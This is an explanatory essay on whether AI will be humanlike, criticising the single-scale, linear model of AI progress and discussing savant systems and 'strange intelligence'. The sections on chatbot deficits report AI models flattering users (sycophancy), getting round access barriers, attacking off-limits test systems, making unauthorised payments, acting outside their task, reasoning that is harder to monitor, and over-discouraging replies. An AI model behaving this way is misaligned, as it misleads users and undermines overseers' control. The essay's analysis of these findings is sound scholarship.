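# Familiar and Strange Intelligence: Whether AI Minds Will Resemble Human Ones, and the Case Against a Linear Model of AI Progress

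## What is the linear model of AI progress?

The linear model of AI progress is the view that intelligent systems, living or artificial, can be ranked at least roughly on one scale from less to more intelligent, and that AI is moving up it. In this model, AI starts as narrow AI, which does one kind of task. It then becomes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has broad ability and which most writers place at about the human level, and finally superintelligence, which greatly exceeds people in virtually all cognitive domains. The model is compatible with any rate of progress, whether the climb takes two years or two centuries.

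Whether AI minds will resemble human ones depends partly on whether the linear model is right. Many people take the model to mean that AI will be humanlike for a while before it surpasses us. A government that treats humanlike AI as its warning sign might therefore never get the warning. An employer might infer from a system's high exam score that it can do the rest of the job. The philosopher Susan Schneider argues that AI could surpass people without ever being humanlike. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) go further and deny that intelligence can be reduced to a single non-arbitrary number.

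### Some vocabulary

Most of the recent systems in this debate are neural networks, which are programs with a very large number of adjustable values and a design loosely based on brain cells. Training sets those values. The network produces an output for an example, and a procedure then adjusts the values slightly in the direction that would have improved the output. Training repeats this an enormous number of times. A language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, is first trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Grammar and facts help with that prediction, so the network learns them without anyone programming them in.

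Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The network attempts a task, such as a maths problem, and receives a score. The procedure then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from an automatic check of the answer or from people's ratings.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. One example is MATH, a set of high-school math competition problems. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reports in the *From GPT-4 to AGI* chapter of *Situational Awareness* that the best models solved about 5% of MATH in 2021, about 50% by mid-2022 and over 90% by 2024. Most claims about AI progress rest on scores like these, which need careful interpretation. The computer scientist Mitchell (2021) points out in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* that benchmarks with names like "reading comprehension" test only a limited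 version of the named skill. Networks can also find shortcuts, which are statistical patterns in the questions that let them answer correctly without the skill.

### From narrow AI to superintelligence

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave an early description of the linear model's highest stage. I. J. Good, a statistician and colleague of Alan Turing, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind.

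The inventor Ray Kurzweil described the lower levels of the scale in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He defined narrow AI as AI that performs a specific function at human level or better. The standard example is IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which ranks below humans on the scale despite beating them at chess, because chess is all it can do. In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel gives a sharper test, which is that people typically have to reprogram a narrow system when its context or specification changes a little. Kurzweil expected narrow AI to grow steadily less narrow as researchers combined methods. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil's book predicts that by 2029 a machine will pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell machine from person by conversation, and that the "singularity", a point of drastically accelerating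 change, will come around 2045.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has the most explicit version of the linear model. Bostrom wrote that the best AI at the time was "far below the human baseline on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability". A machine might later reach that baseline, then match the combined intellect of all humanity, and finally attain "strong superintelligence", vastly beyond humanity's combined intellect. The book draws this as a rising curve. The reading guide *Superintelligence 6* also highlights the "crossover", the point on the curve after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and treats the curve's shape as an example, not a forecast.

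The middle stage, human-level AI, is the hardest to define. Google DeepMind researchers described AGI in 2025 as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Goertzel has long argued that generality is an abstract idea with no inherent connection to humans, and that people aim for "human-level" AGI because it is a concrete target. He also expects any general intelligence with finite resources to learn some kinds of things much more efficiently than others.

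Recent versions of the linear model compare AI systems to students at successive stages of school. Aschenbrenner compared OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high-schooler. Extending the trend, he found it "strikingly plausible" that models would do an AI researcher's work by 2027. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar comparison at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. In the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*, he likens GPT-3 to a high school student, GPT-4 to a college student and GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert. Although both men are well informed, Altman placed GPT-3 and GPT-4 at least one stage of schooling higher than Aschenbrenner did.

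You can guess a child's reading level, arithmetic and much else from their school year. GPT-2, which Aschenbrenner compares to a preschooler, had a mix of abilities that no preschooler has. It could write a semi-coherent paragraph about the American Civil War (the best of ten tries) but, by his account, could barely count to five. Aschenbrenner calls the comparison "difficult and flawed" and concedes that GPT-4 was far better than smart high-schoolers at some tasks and unable to do others, but he thinks the "raw intelligence" was mostly there. A critique in Lawfare lists the high-schooler comparison as his first leap of faith and notes that it is the baseline for the rest of his argument.

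### What an intelligence explosion needs

Graphs of an intelligence explosion usually show time on the horizontal axis and intelligence on the vertical axis. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe, this only makes sense if intelligences can be ranked from lower to higher. If they can't, any exponential growth must be in something other than intelligence.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) sets out the argument in steps. "AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" means one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" means one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers argues that there will be AI, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++, unless a disaster or a decision to stop intervenes. The last step comes from Good and rests on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis,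 that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers acknowledges that the argument assumes intelligence can be compared between systems, since "AI+" would otherwise have no meaning.

The claim that there will be an intelligence explosion depends on how far apart machines are in intelligence, not just on how they rank. If five generations of machines score 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, their scores grow exponentially. If each score is replaced with its base-2 logarithm, the same machines score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the ranking is unchanged but the growth is linear. Chalmers accepts that for any measure on which the argument for an explosion succeeds, there will almost certainly be a rescaled one on which it fails. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit our intuitive judgements of intelligence well enough. Bostrom also relies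 on distances when he suggests, following Eliezer Yudkowsky, that Einstein is probably closer in intelligence to the village idiot than to a superintelligence.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists and examines claims about how fast it will grow. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. Most proponents of the singularity hypothesis claim even faster, hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18 months.

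It is unclear what would be increasing in a thousandfold increase. Hardware is the obvious thing to count. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown at the same rate, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent over that period. Thorstad expects many readers to find that implausible, and reasonably asks anyone who accepts it to say which notion of intelligence makes it true.

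Chalmers also gives a version of the argument for an explosion that doesn't rely on general intelligence. It requires only a narrower capacity that amplifies itself, so that systems with more of it are proportionately better at building systems with still more of it. His example is programming ability. If people can build systems that program better than people do, programming ability can explode whether or not general intelligence exists. Other abilities would increase only as far as they correlate with programming ability. Chalmers finds this more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy, and he warns that correlations found among humans need not hold among machines. An explosion is therefore possible even if the linear model is false, but there is no guarantee that all abilities would rise together.

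### Three separate claims

People who talk about AI "reaching human level" often run together three claims:

- Any two minds can be ranked: one is more intelligent than the other, or they are about equal.
- One number summarises a mind's abilities well, so that the number lets you predict how the mind will do on most particular tasks.
- AI must pass through a humanlike stage before it surpasses us.

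A hypothetical example shows how the first two differ. A person scores 5 out of 10 on both writing and interpreting pictures, while a machine scores 9 on writing and 2 on pictures. With equal weights, the machine leads 5.5 to 5. If writing gets only a third of the weight, the machine falls behind, with about 4.3 to the person's 5. The scores don't determine which weights to use. Even if everyone agreed on equal weights, and so on a ranking, the machine's 5.5 would be a poor guide to how well it interprets pictures.

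A machine with 9 and 9, however, beats the person under any weights. Good's definition therefore makes sense without a single scale, because it requires superiority in every intellectual activity. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, with its "virtually all" domains, is close to this. His remark about "any reasonable metric" applies the same reasoning to machines below human level, since nobody has to pick a metric if all of them give the same ranking. The problem arises between these cases, where a machine is better at some things and worse at others, and "human level" lies in that range.

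Even if a single scale measured intelligence perfectly, AI might not pass through a humanlike stage as it improved. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare AI progress to climbing a mountain. Every hiker who reaches the summit passes the three-quarter mark, but they can take different paths to it. Similarly, a machine could equal a person overall by being far better at half the tasks and far worse at the other half. Conversely, early AI could be humanlike even if no such scale exists. One route to AI that Chalmers considers is brain emulation, which simulates a brain's workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. If that route came first, early AI would be very humanlike.

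The ladder's best-known authors also don't all expect a humanlike stage. In a passage quoted in the blog post *General artificial intelligences will be aliens*, Bostrom says he expects most AIs to be "extremely alien", with very different strengths and weaknesses early on, though they could eventually overcome any initial weakness. Good, by contrast, thought people would probably build the first ultraintelligent machine in man's "own image", out of vast artificial neural circuitry. He declined to guess what principles later machines would use.

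### Earlier critics

Long before chatbots, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the belief that AI research has been inching along a continuum from the start, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress towards the end of it. He called this the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing.

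Mitchell restates the point as the fallacy that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. Her examples are Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and GPT-3, each of which somebody hailed as a first step or a step towards something general. Like Dreyfus, she thinks the unexpected obstacle has always been common sense. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, a workshop report by Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), says the reason for doubt is that a chess computer's intelligence may differ so much from everyday human intelligence that advances in one don't carry over to the other.

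Deep Blue only ever played chess, but GPT-3 led within three years to GPT-4, which could do a much wider range of things. Aschenbrenner attributes this advance largely to more computing power and better algorithms. Mitchell is right that one striking result doesn't show that general intelligence is near, but GPT-3 was a step towards broader AI. In any case, the fallacy concerns the path of research, so someone could believe in a perfect scale of intelligence and still deny that building chess programs moves research up it.

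In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium in 2017, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, objects that technical people, including Bostrom, graph intelligence on a single scale, as if it were loudness in decibels. He asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus, a horse and a gorilla, and says there is no scientific evidence for any such ranking. Kelly sees intelligence as a combination of many kinds of thinking, each with its own continuum. Squirrels, for example, remember where they put several thousand acorns. He considers human intelligence one odd combination in a corner of the space of possible minds. He expects many new varieties of mind to appear, more like the Cambrian explosion than the intelligence explosion Good foresaw.

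Kelly also asked Kurzweil for evidence that AI was getting exponentially smarter. Kurzweil replied that each new level of ability requires an exponential improvement in computation and algorithms, and that AI therefore reaches new levels at a linear pace. He kept the idea that AI rises through levels of ability but gave up the claim that this rise is explosive.

The animal challenge is a good objection to the claim that any two minds can be ranked. But Kelly goes too far when he concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, because a machine that was better than us at everything would be smarter however we weighted the different abilities. Kelly replies that no such machine will exist, because engineering always involves trade-offs. He points out that after two centuries of industry, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task that person does. But trade-offs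 force a machine to be worse at one thing in order to be better at another only when its resources are fixed. A machine with vastly more computation and memory than a brain could do each task worse than a specialized machine with the same resources, and still do every task better than a person.

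## Why does Susan Schneider think AI could surpass people without first becoming humanlike?

Even if AI one day beats people at every task, it needn't resemble them at any earlier stage. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, defends this view by looking at the chatbots that already exist. (LLM stands for large language model. The journal issue carries the date November 2024, but Schneider finished the paper in January 2025 and it appeared online a year later. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite it as "The Global Brain Argument".)

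Schneider rejects the assumption that AGI has to come before superintelligence. This assumption is part of what she calls the Standard View, which she finds in Bostrom, Yudkowsky and a well-known AI textbook. On this view, superintelligence follows soon after AGI because the AGI can improve itself and its successors can do the same. Schneider accepts much of the Standard View, including that humanity may get only one chance to control a superintelligence and that failure could be catastrophic.

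### Strict AGI, savant systems and hyperintelligence

Whether AI must reach AGI before it surpasses people depends on what AGI means. Schneider takes AGI to usually mean AI that behaves indistinguishably from a normal human on cognitive tasks, and she calls this "strict AGI". Some definitions also include perception. The standard is based on behaviour, so a machine could meet it while running algorithms quite unlike the brain's.

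General intelligence is a much broader category than humanlike intelligence, and dogs and octopuses have it too. Schneider describes a general intelligence as one that combines information from different senses and subjects and responds flexibly to goals and new situations. A dog does this, although its abilities clearly differ from a person's.

A "savant system" (a label with an unhappy history among autistic people) has some abilities far beyond ours and marked deficits relative to us. Schneider uses "hyperintelligence" for both savant systems and superintelligence. The name is a little misleading, since a hyperintelligent system can be much worse than people at many things. Schneider evidently means only general systems, because she contrasts chatbots with the "calculator-like" intelligence of programs that play chess and Go. Read literally, though, the definition of a savant system would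 also cover the chess computer Deep Blue.

### The "dumbing down" argument

Schneider starts by arguing that chatbots are already general. Early ones handled only text, but the major ones now take in and produce images and speech too, and they can connect almost any topic with any other. They also exceed people in speed and breadth. No human can find ten quotations defining AGI in milliseconds, write a ten-page paper in seconds or draw on much of the internet to answer a question. But chatbots also have faults that normal adults mostly lack, such as making up facts.

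Even if engineers fixed all of those faults, the chatbot still wouldn't be strict AGI, because it would be too fast and know too much. Its designers would have to "dumb down" its best skills to match a normal human, and Schneider finds it hard to see why they would do that just to satisfy a definition. AI may therefore go from savant system to superintelligence without ever being strict AGI. She suggests that a hybrid of language models and symbolic AI, which manipulates explicit symbols and rules, might reach superintelligence. She doesn't predict that any system will, and allows that AI may stay deficient in reasoning about consciousness, emotions or morality.

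In the earlier example, a person scores 5 on both writing and interpreting pictures, while a machine scores 9 and 2. As the machine gets better at pictures, its second score rises from 2 to 9. When that score reaches the person's 5, the machine scores 9 and 5, which is still not a human profile. Strict AGI requires every ability to be in the human range at the same time. If one ability has already risen above that range and never comes back down, the machine can no longer meet that requirement.

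Designers could have better reasons to remove an AI's skill than satisfying a definition, and the best would be that the skill is dangerous. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document released with the model, Astra has reached the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. With the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model with this ability and added protections against harmful use. This gives Schneider some support, since OpenAI kept even a skill that worried it. A company that wanted a humanlike companion could have a chatbot type slowly and feign ignorance, but the chatbot would still have its skills.

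Part of the argument succeeds only because the strict standard is so easy to fail, though. If speed counts, any AI that answers at computer speed fails, as would a perfect simulation of a person running at double speed. Even if speed doesn't count, a chatbot fails on breadth, because no one person knows as many subjects. But a brain emulation of the kind Chalmers considers, running at normal speed, could be strict AGI. Schneider's argument therefore applies to AI built roughly as chatbots are, and other routes to AI might well pass through a humanlike stage.

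### Do chatbots still have the deficits she lists?

Schneider names hallucination, sycophancy, bias and erratic behaviour as deficits in today's chatbots. The case against strict AGI would hold even if all four disappeared, but her claim that these chatbots are savants depends on their having some serious weaknesses. As of 2026, companies have reduced hallucination, sycophancy and erratic behaviour but have not eliminated them. Bias also persists, but chatbots were never clearly more biased than people.

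Schneider suspects that **hallucination**, the fabrication of answers, is inherent to language models because they extrapolate from patterns in their training data. She expected techniques such as looking up documents to reduce it without eliminating it, and that is roughly what has happened. HalluHard, a benchmark from February 2026, has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each with two follow-ups. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, the best system, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated in about 30% of cases, compared with about 60% without search. On the research questions, search cut the model's rate of errors in the references themselves from 38.6% to 7%, but the model still credited real sources with claims they don't support 29.5% of the time.

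Newer models make fewer factual errors, but progress is uneven. On past conversations in which users had flagged factual errors, OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But language models that write code still sometimes refer to software packages that don't exist. According to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages mentioned by each of five recent models didn't exist, and the best of these models did about as well as the best model of 2024.

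Most adults couldn't answer HalluHard's questions about case law or medical guidelines either, so a high error rate alone doesn't put a chatbot below them. But most adults would admit they didn't know. A model that knows more isn't necessarily better at recognising what it doesn't know. The newsletter The Batch reports in *Behold Mythos!* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first among the models tested in factual recall but only 15th on a measure of how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined or admitted ignorance.

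Chatbots also make mistakes on much easier questions. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked five of them the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports accurate answers to many questions but some outdated or inconsistent ones. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the test, several chatbots correctly dated England's last major football trophy to 2025 on some days and wrongly to 2022 on others. A person who knows the right answer one day rarely gets it wrong the next. DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister in mid-September, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, thinks the real problem is that chatbots always sound equally confident, so users can't tell which answers are out of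 date.

**Sycophancy** is the tendency to match a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. Schneider traces it to training on user feedback, since users tend to prefer answers that agree with them. She thinks most people are not ordinarily sycophantic. The literature review in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites research on relationship advice in which AI systems endorsed users' actions more often than humans did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study of medical and mathematical questions in which models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases and, in 14.7% of cases, switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user disagreed.

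OpenAI rolled back a version of GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was sycophantic, and later trained against the behaviour, according to a source listed in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026). Anthropic reports that sycophancy and hallucination are "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, compared with Sonnet 4.6. The new model gives slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging or moralising, so the correction may have partly overshot.

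However, Schneider suggests that sycophantic chatbots may persist because they attract more users. Earlier research reviewed in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* makes this plausible, since participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) cites a *Nature* study in which Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

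**Bias** fits the list least well. Schneider's main example is an analysis of more than 5,000 images from the image generator Stable Diffusion, which found that the generator amplified racial and gender stereotypes. But people stereotype too, and Schneider mentions confirmation bias, statistical fallacies and favouritism towards one's own group. She argues that the causes differ, since a machine's bias can come from lopsided or deliberately corrupted data, while a person's can come from fatigue, emotion or a working memory that holds only a few items. This difference doesn't make machine bias worse than ours. In the 2026 test, Full Fact found that no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind its more sensitive civic questions, but several presented rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

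**Erratic behaviour** has changed the most. Schneider's example is Sydney, the alter ego of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in February 2023 produced messages about hacking computers and tried to break up a New York Times reporter's marriage. She noted that such episodes had become rarer but worried that upgrades could bring new ones. AI systems now carry out long tasks with real software, so the troubling cases tend to be actions. OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in several tests of this:

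| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits part of a hacking test | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused a misaligned outcome in workplace software, such as an unauthorised payment | 18.8% | 3.4% |

OpenAI designed these tests to provoke failures and ran them without its usual safeguards, so they don't show how often the models misbehave in normal use. In the workplace test, for instance, telling the models when to ask for the user's approval cut the rates to 8.0% and 3.0%. Even so, the comparison goes against Schneider's worry, because the upgraded model behaved much better. In coding tasks, OpenAI attributes most of the remaining misbehaviour to eagerness to finish and to reading instructions too permissively. Many employees have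 those faults, but few would attack their employer's test systems more than half the time when a problem proved too hard.

One improved model doesn't settle the matter. OpenAI warns that a lack of failures in these tests doesn't show that Astra is reliable elsewhere, and it found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's. In 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

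### Does anyone hold the strict view?

Google DeepMind defines AGI as "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". This sets only a minimum, so a system with superhuman skills can qualify without being made less capable. Any superintelligence would also count as AGI, because a system that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains is at least as capable as they are in most. Schneider's objection therefore works only against the strict definition.

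Schneider attributes the strict definition to Bostrom, Yudkowsky, and Goertzel and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin, but the attribution fits Bostrom poorly. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote his description of machines with "enough general intelligence to substitute for humans across the board". A substitute has to do the work well enough, and it can be faster or better informed than the person it replaces. Bostrom also expected most AIs to be alien in both their motives and their abilities. In the passage quoted in *General artificial intelligences will be aliens*, he sees no reason to expect a typical AI to feel love, hate or pride, because recreating such complex traits would take deliberate and expensive effort. The attribution doesn't fit Goertzel either, because he separates generality from human traits.

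The strict view has more influence on the milestones people choose. A machine passes the Turing test by being mistaken for a person, so one that gave itself away by knowing too much would fail. Comparing chatbots with high-school or PhD students also encourages people to imagine that they have all of a student's abilities. Schneider's argument is a good corrective to these habits of thought, but it doesn't refute the theorists she cites.

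Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree with Schneider that strict AGI isn't a necessary step, and they use their mountain comparison to show that this holds even if a single scale can measure intelligence. They then deny that the mountain has a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark, and say only that Schneider "might also be" rejecting the scale. She writes that AI "continues to get smarter" and describes the advance from GPT-2 to GPT-4 as a leap in intelligence. This wording doesn't show whether she accepts a single scale, because a model that improves at nearly everything is smarter under almost any weighting of abilities.

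### Watching for the wrong sign

Schneider sees a practical danger that people waiting for a humanlike machine will overlook the systems that already exist. If superintelligence can arrive without strict AGI, they may never get the warning they expect, and the only chance to control it could pass before anyone is ready.

Her example of something people might overlook is a "global brain", a hyperintelligent system spread across the internet that draws on linked services such as search, email and maps. She argues that hyperintelligent AI exists, that at least one such system is or will become a global brain, and that people who exchange information with it in both directions, through phones, social media or brain implants, become part of it. Savant systems count as hyperintelligent, so she can treat the first premise as already true without waiting for superintelligence. She is less sure that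 a global brain exists yet, but expects one within five to ten years if current trends continue. It would be more like an economy or a flock of birds than the Terminator, because it would have no body and be scattered across continents.

The warning about humanlike machines doesn't depend on accepting the global brain, and it also holds under the looser definition of AGI. A system that matches people at only four tasks in ten isn't AGI by Google DeepMind's standard, but one of those four could be breaking into computer networks. A better approach is to watch for particular dangerous abilities, as OpenAI does with its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. When OpenAI determined that Astra might reach that threshold, it tightened security and monitoring even for use by its own staff. The threshold works even if the system is very unlike a person, provided somebody has thought of the ability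 in advance and knows how to test for it.

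## What makes an intelligence familiar or strange?

Schneider's term "savant system" describes a machine by what it does well and badly. Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose a broader pair of terms that also covers how a mind works. They call an intelligence familiar to the degree that it thinks like us and strange to the degree that it doesn't. The idea began with Chilson, then Schwitzgebel's PhD student, although she wasn't the first to use the phrase "strange intelligence" for AI.

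How familiar an intelligence is depends on who "we" are, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel want people to settle that openly. To someone from a rich, industrialised Western society, a neighbour's intelligence is more familiar than a hunter-gatherer's. To the hunter-gatherer, the Westerner's intelligence is the less familiar one. Familiarity doesn't make either kind of intelligence better. Chilson and Schwitzgebel admit that their terms are human-centred, but they prefer them to a scale of intelligence that looks objective while favouring the skills we happen to value.

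Familiarity also comes in degrees. Dogs are more familiar to us than octopuses in most respects. A dog has the same basic body plan as we do, with one brain at the end of one spine. An octopus spreads its processing among several loosely connected neural centres, as Schwitzgebel notes in *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness* (2026). It also evolved in such a different environment that we struggle to understand its goals. Still, like us, octopuses have bodies, find their way around the natural world, eat and mate. Chatbots do none of this, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI the strangest intelligence we have met so far.

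A mind can resemble ours outwardly, by acting as we do on tasks that take intelligence, or inwardly, by using the same underlying mechanisms. The inward comparison includes how fast the mind works, how much it does at once, which shortcuts it takes, how it checks itself for errors, and what habits it has learned. Chilson and Schwitzgebel illustrate the difference with flight, which evolved separately in several lineages. Bees and birds both fly, but they use different mechanisms, so different conditions will keep them from flying.

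### The Turing test and outward familiarity

On this account, the Turing test measures outward familiarity in speech, not how the machine produces it. Language models can now pass the test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture, judges took it for the human in 73% of games, more often than they chose the real person. With only minimal instructions, the same model convinced them 36% of the time. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, did so 23% of the time, which suggests that even simple rules can produce some outward familiarity.

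Some of the judges' most accurate verdicts came when they picked a witness as the human because the witness didn't know something any AI should know. A model therefore has to pretend not to know some things to pass. This fits Schneider's point about dumbing down, except that the designers only had to tell the model to play a character and didn't have to remove any knowledge.

It also matters which people the machine has to resemble. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran the test in Finland, in Finnish, with ChatGPT 5.2. They expected the model to fail because it would have seen much less Finnish than English in training, and because everyday Finnish differs a lot from the formal language. Of the 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose wrongly and 3 were too unsure to count either way. With so few judges, Finns might still be able to identify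 the human as often as two times in three, but there was no sign of the large cultural weakness the researchers had predicted. Judges who relied on language did worse than chance, often because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author.

Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the Turing test shows whether a system can pass as a member of a particular social world, not how intelligent it is. They cite an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear. So climbers could find a machine strange even when it is familiar to people who have only read about climbing.

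### Reasons to expect AI to be strange

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be strange for several reasons. It isn't a living organism, evolution didn't shape it, and it lacks the needs that all living things share. It runs on inorganic hardware. Its makers give it its goals, whereas an animal's goals come from its need to stay alive.

In a book draft, *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel also describes architectural differences between computers and brains. Standard computers take steps very quickly and mostly one after another, while brains are slower but do an enormous number of things at once. Computer hardware also stays the same as it runs, while a brain is always changing. A chatbot may not even run on a single machine, because servers in different cities may handle different parts of one conversation.

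Some of these reasons are weaker than others. The material probably doesn't matter much in itself, since a brain emulation could run on silicon chips and still work like a brain. The contrast between sequential computers and parallel brains is also weaker for neural networks than for ordinary programs, because the chips that run these networks do thousands of calculations at once. The list also leaves out the best reason to expect some familiarity, which is that language models learn from human-written text.

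Makers also have less control over an AI's goals than "imposed" suggests. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes AI as grown more than designed and warns that it may not generalise from human principles as a person would. His example is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AI agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that were outside their task and against the spirit of their training. People also follow the letter of a rule and ignore its spirit, so one incident proves little. But this is the right kind of evidence to look for, because it concerns how a system applies what it has learned rather than what the system is made of.

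### The shortcuts argument

Schwitzgebel makes a more general argument in a blog post, *Strange Intelligence, Strange Philosophy* (2023). Every mind is limited, and the world is too complicated for it to work out in full, so it has to use simplified models and shortcuts. Schwitzgebel takes this idea from the "Stanford school" in the philosophy of science and also points to the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's work on heuristics, or rules of thumb. There is rarely one best way to simplify, and each way has strengths and weaknesses. A mind built very differently from ours will probably simplify differently, so we should expect it to do far better than us at some things and to make mistakes elsewhere that look stupid to us.

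Our own mistakes would look just as stupid to a mind that didn't share them. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after you measure them.

Schwitzgebel's main example is AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion 4–1 at the board game Go in 2016. Neither people nor programs can check every possible continuation in Go, so both have to guess which moves deserve attention. Several of AlphaGo's moves seemed bizarre to experts, and no skilled human would have played them, but they helped it win. In the game it lost, it made mistakes that are typical of simple computer programs and that experts know to avoid.

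The shortcuts argument explains both. AlphaGo used neural networks to suggest promising moves and judge positions, so it looked closely at only a tiny share of the possibilities. Its judgement was sometimes better than human tradition and sometimes worse, so it found good moves that experts would have dismissed but also missed things an expert would have seen.

How often a shortcut fails also depends on the surroundings. People have adapted driving to human eyes, with headlights, lane markings and smooth roads of a consistent colour. Schwitzgebel expects that if we redesigned roads for driverless cars, the cars would make fewer "stupid" mistakes. Some of a machine's seemingly strange weaknesses may therefore come from using it in surroundings designed for humans.

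The argument gives a good reason to expect AI to have different weaknesses from ours, but a poor reason to expect it to stay below human level in those areas. As with Kelly's trade-offs, a machine with enough extra computation and memory could beat us even at the things it does worst. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think instead that people will probably keep beating machines at some things for as long as the architectures differ.

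### An uneven profile and an unfamiliar mechanism

Combining the outward and inward comparisons gives four cases:

| | Inwardly familiar | Inwardly strange |
|---|---|---|
| Outwardly familiar | A neighbour making small talk | GPT-4.5 playing a young person in a five-minute chat |
| Outwardly strange | A person who can name the weekday of any date across several centuries but needs help with daily life | AlphaGo playing Go |

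The neighbour is easy to classify. GPT-4.5 sounds like a person, but it produces its sentences by predicting pieces of words, using a network that learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The person who knows the weekdays has a very unusual mix of abilities, but also a human brain, which presumably sees, remembers and understands speech in much the way other brains do. AlphaGo plays moves that people wouldn't, and its method of choosing them is also beyond human ability.

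Calling AI "strange" can therefore mean that its abilities are uneven by human standards, or that it works by unfamiliar mechanisms. The weekday calculator has uneven abilities but mostly familiar mechanisms, while GPT-4.5 has unfamiliar mechanisms but doesn't show uneven abilities in a short chat. The shortcuts argument connects the two, since unfamiliar mechanisms make uneven abilities more likely, though they don't guarantee them. People who argue about AI often miss that neither an odd mistake nor a humanlike conversation proves whether a system works like us.

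Which cell a system belongs in also depends on the task. GPT-4.5 becomes outwardly strange if you ask it to drop the character and summarise a long book in a few seconds.

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Xeno-Interpretability* that people who call AI "alien" may be talking about its abilities, its goals or its ideas, all of which people can still describe. AlphaGo's best moves were alien ideas in this sense, because players wouldn't have thought of them but could study them afterwards. If professionals then start to play such a move, it becomes familiar even though AlphaGo hasn't changed.

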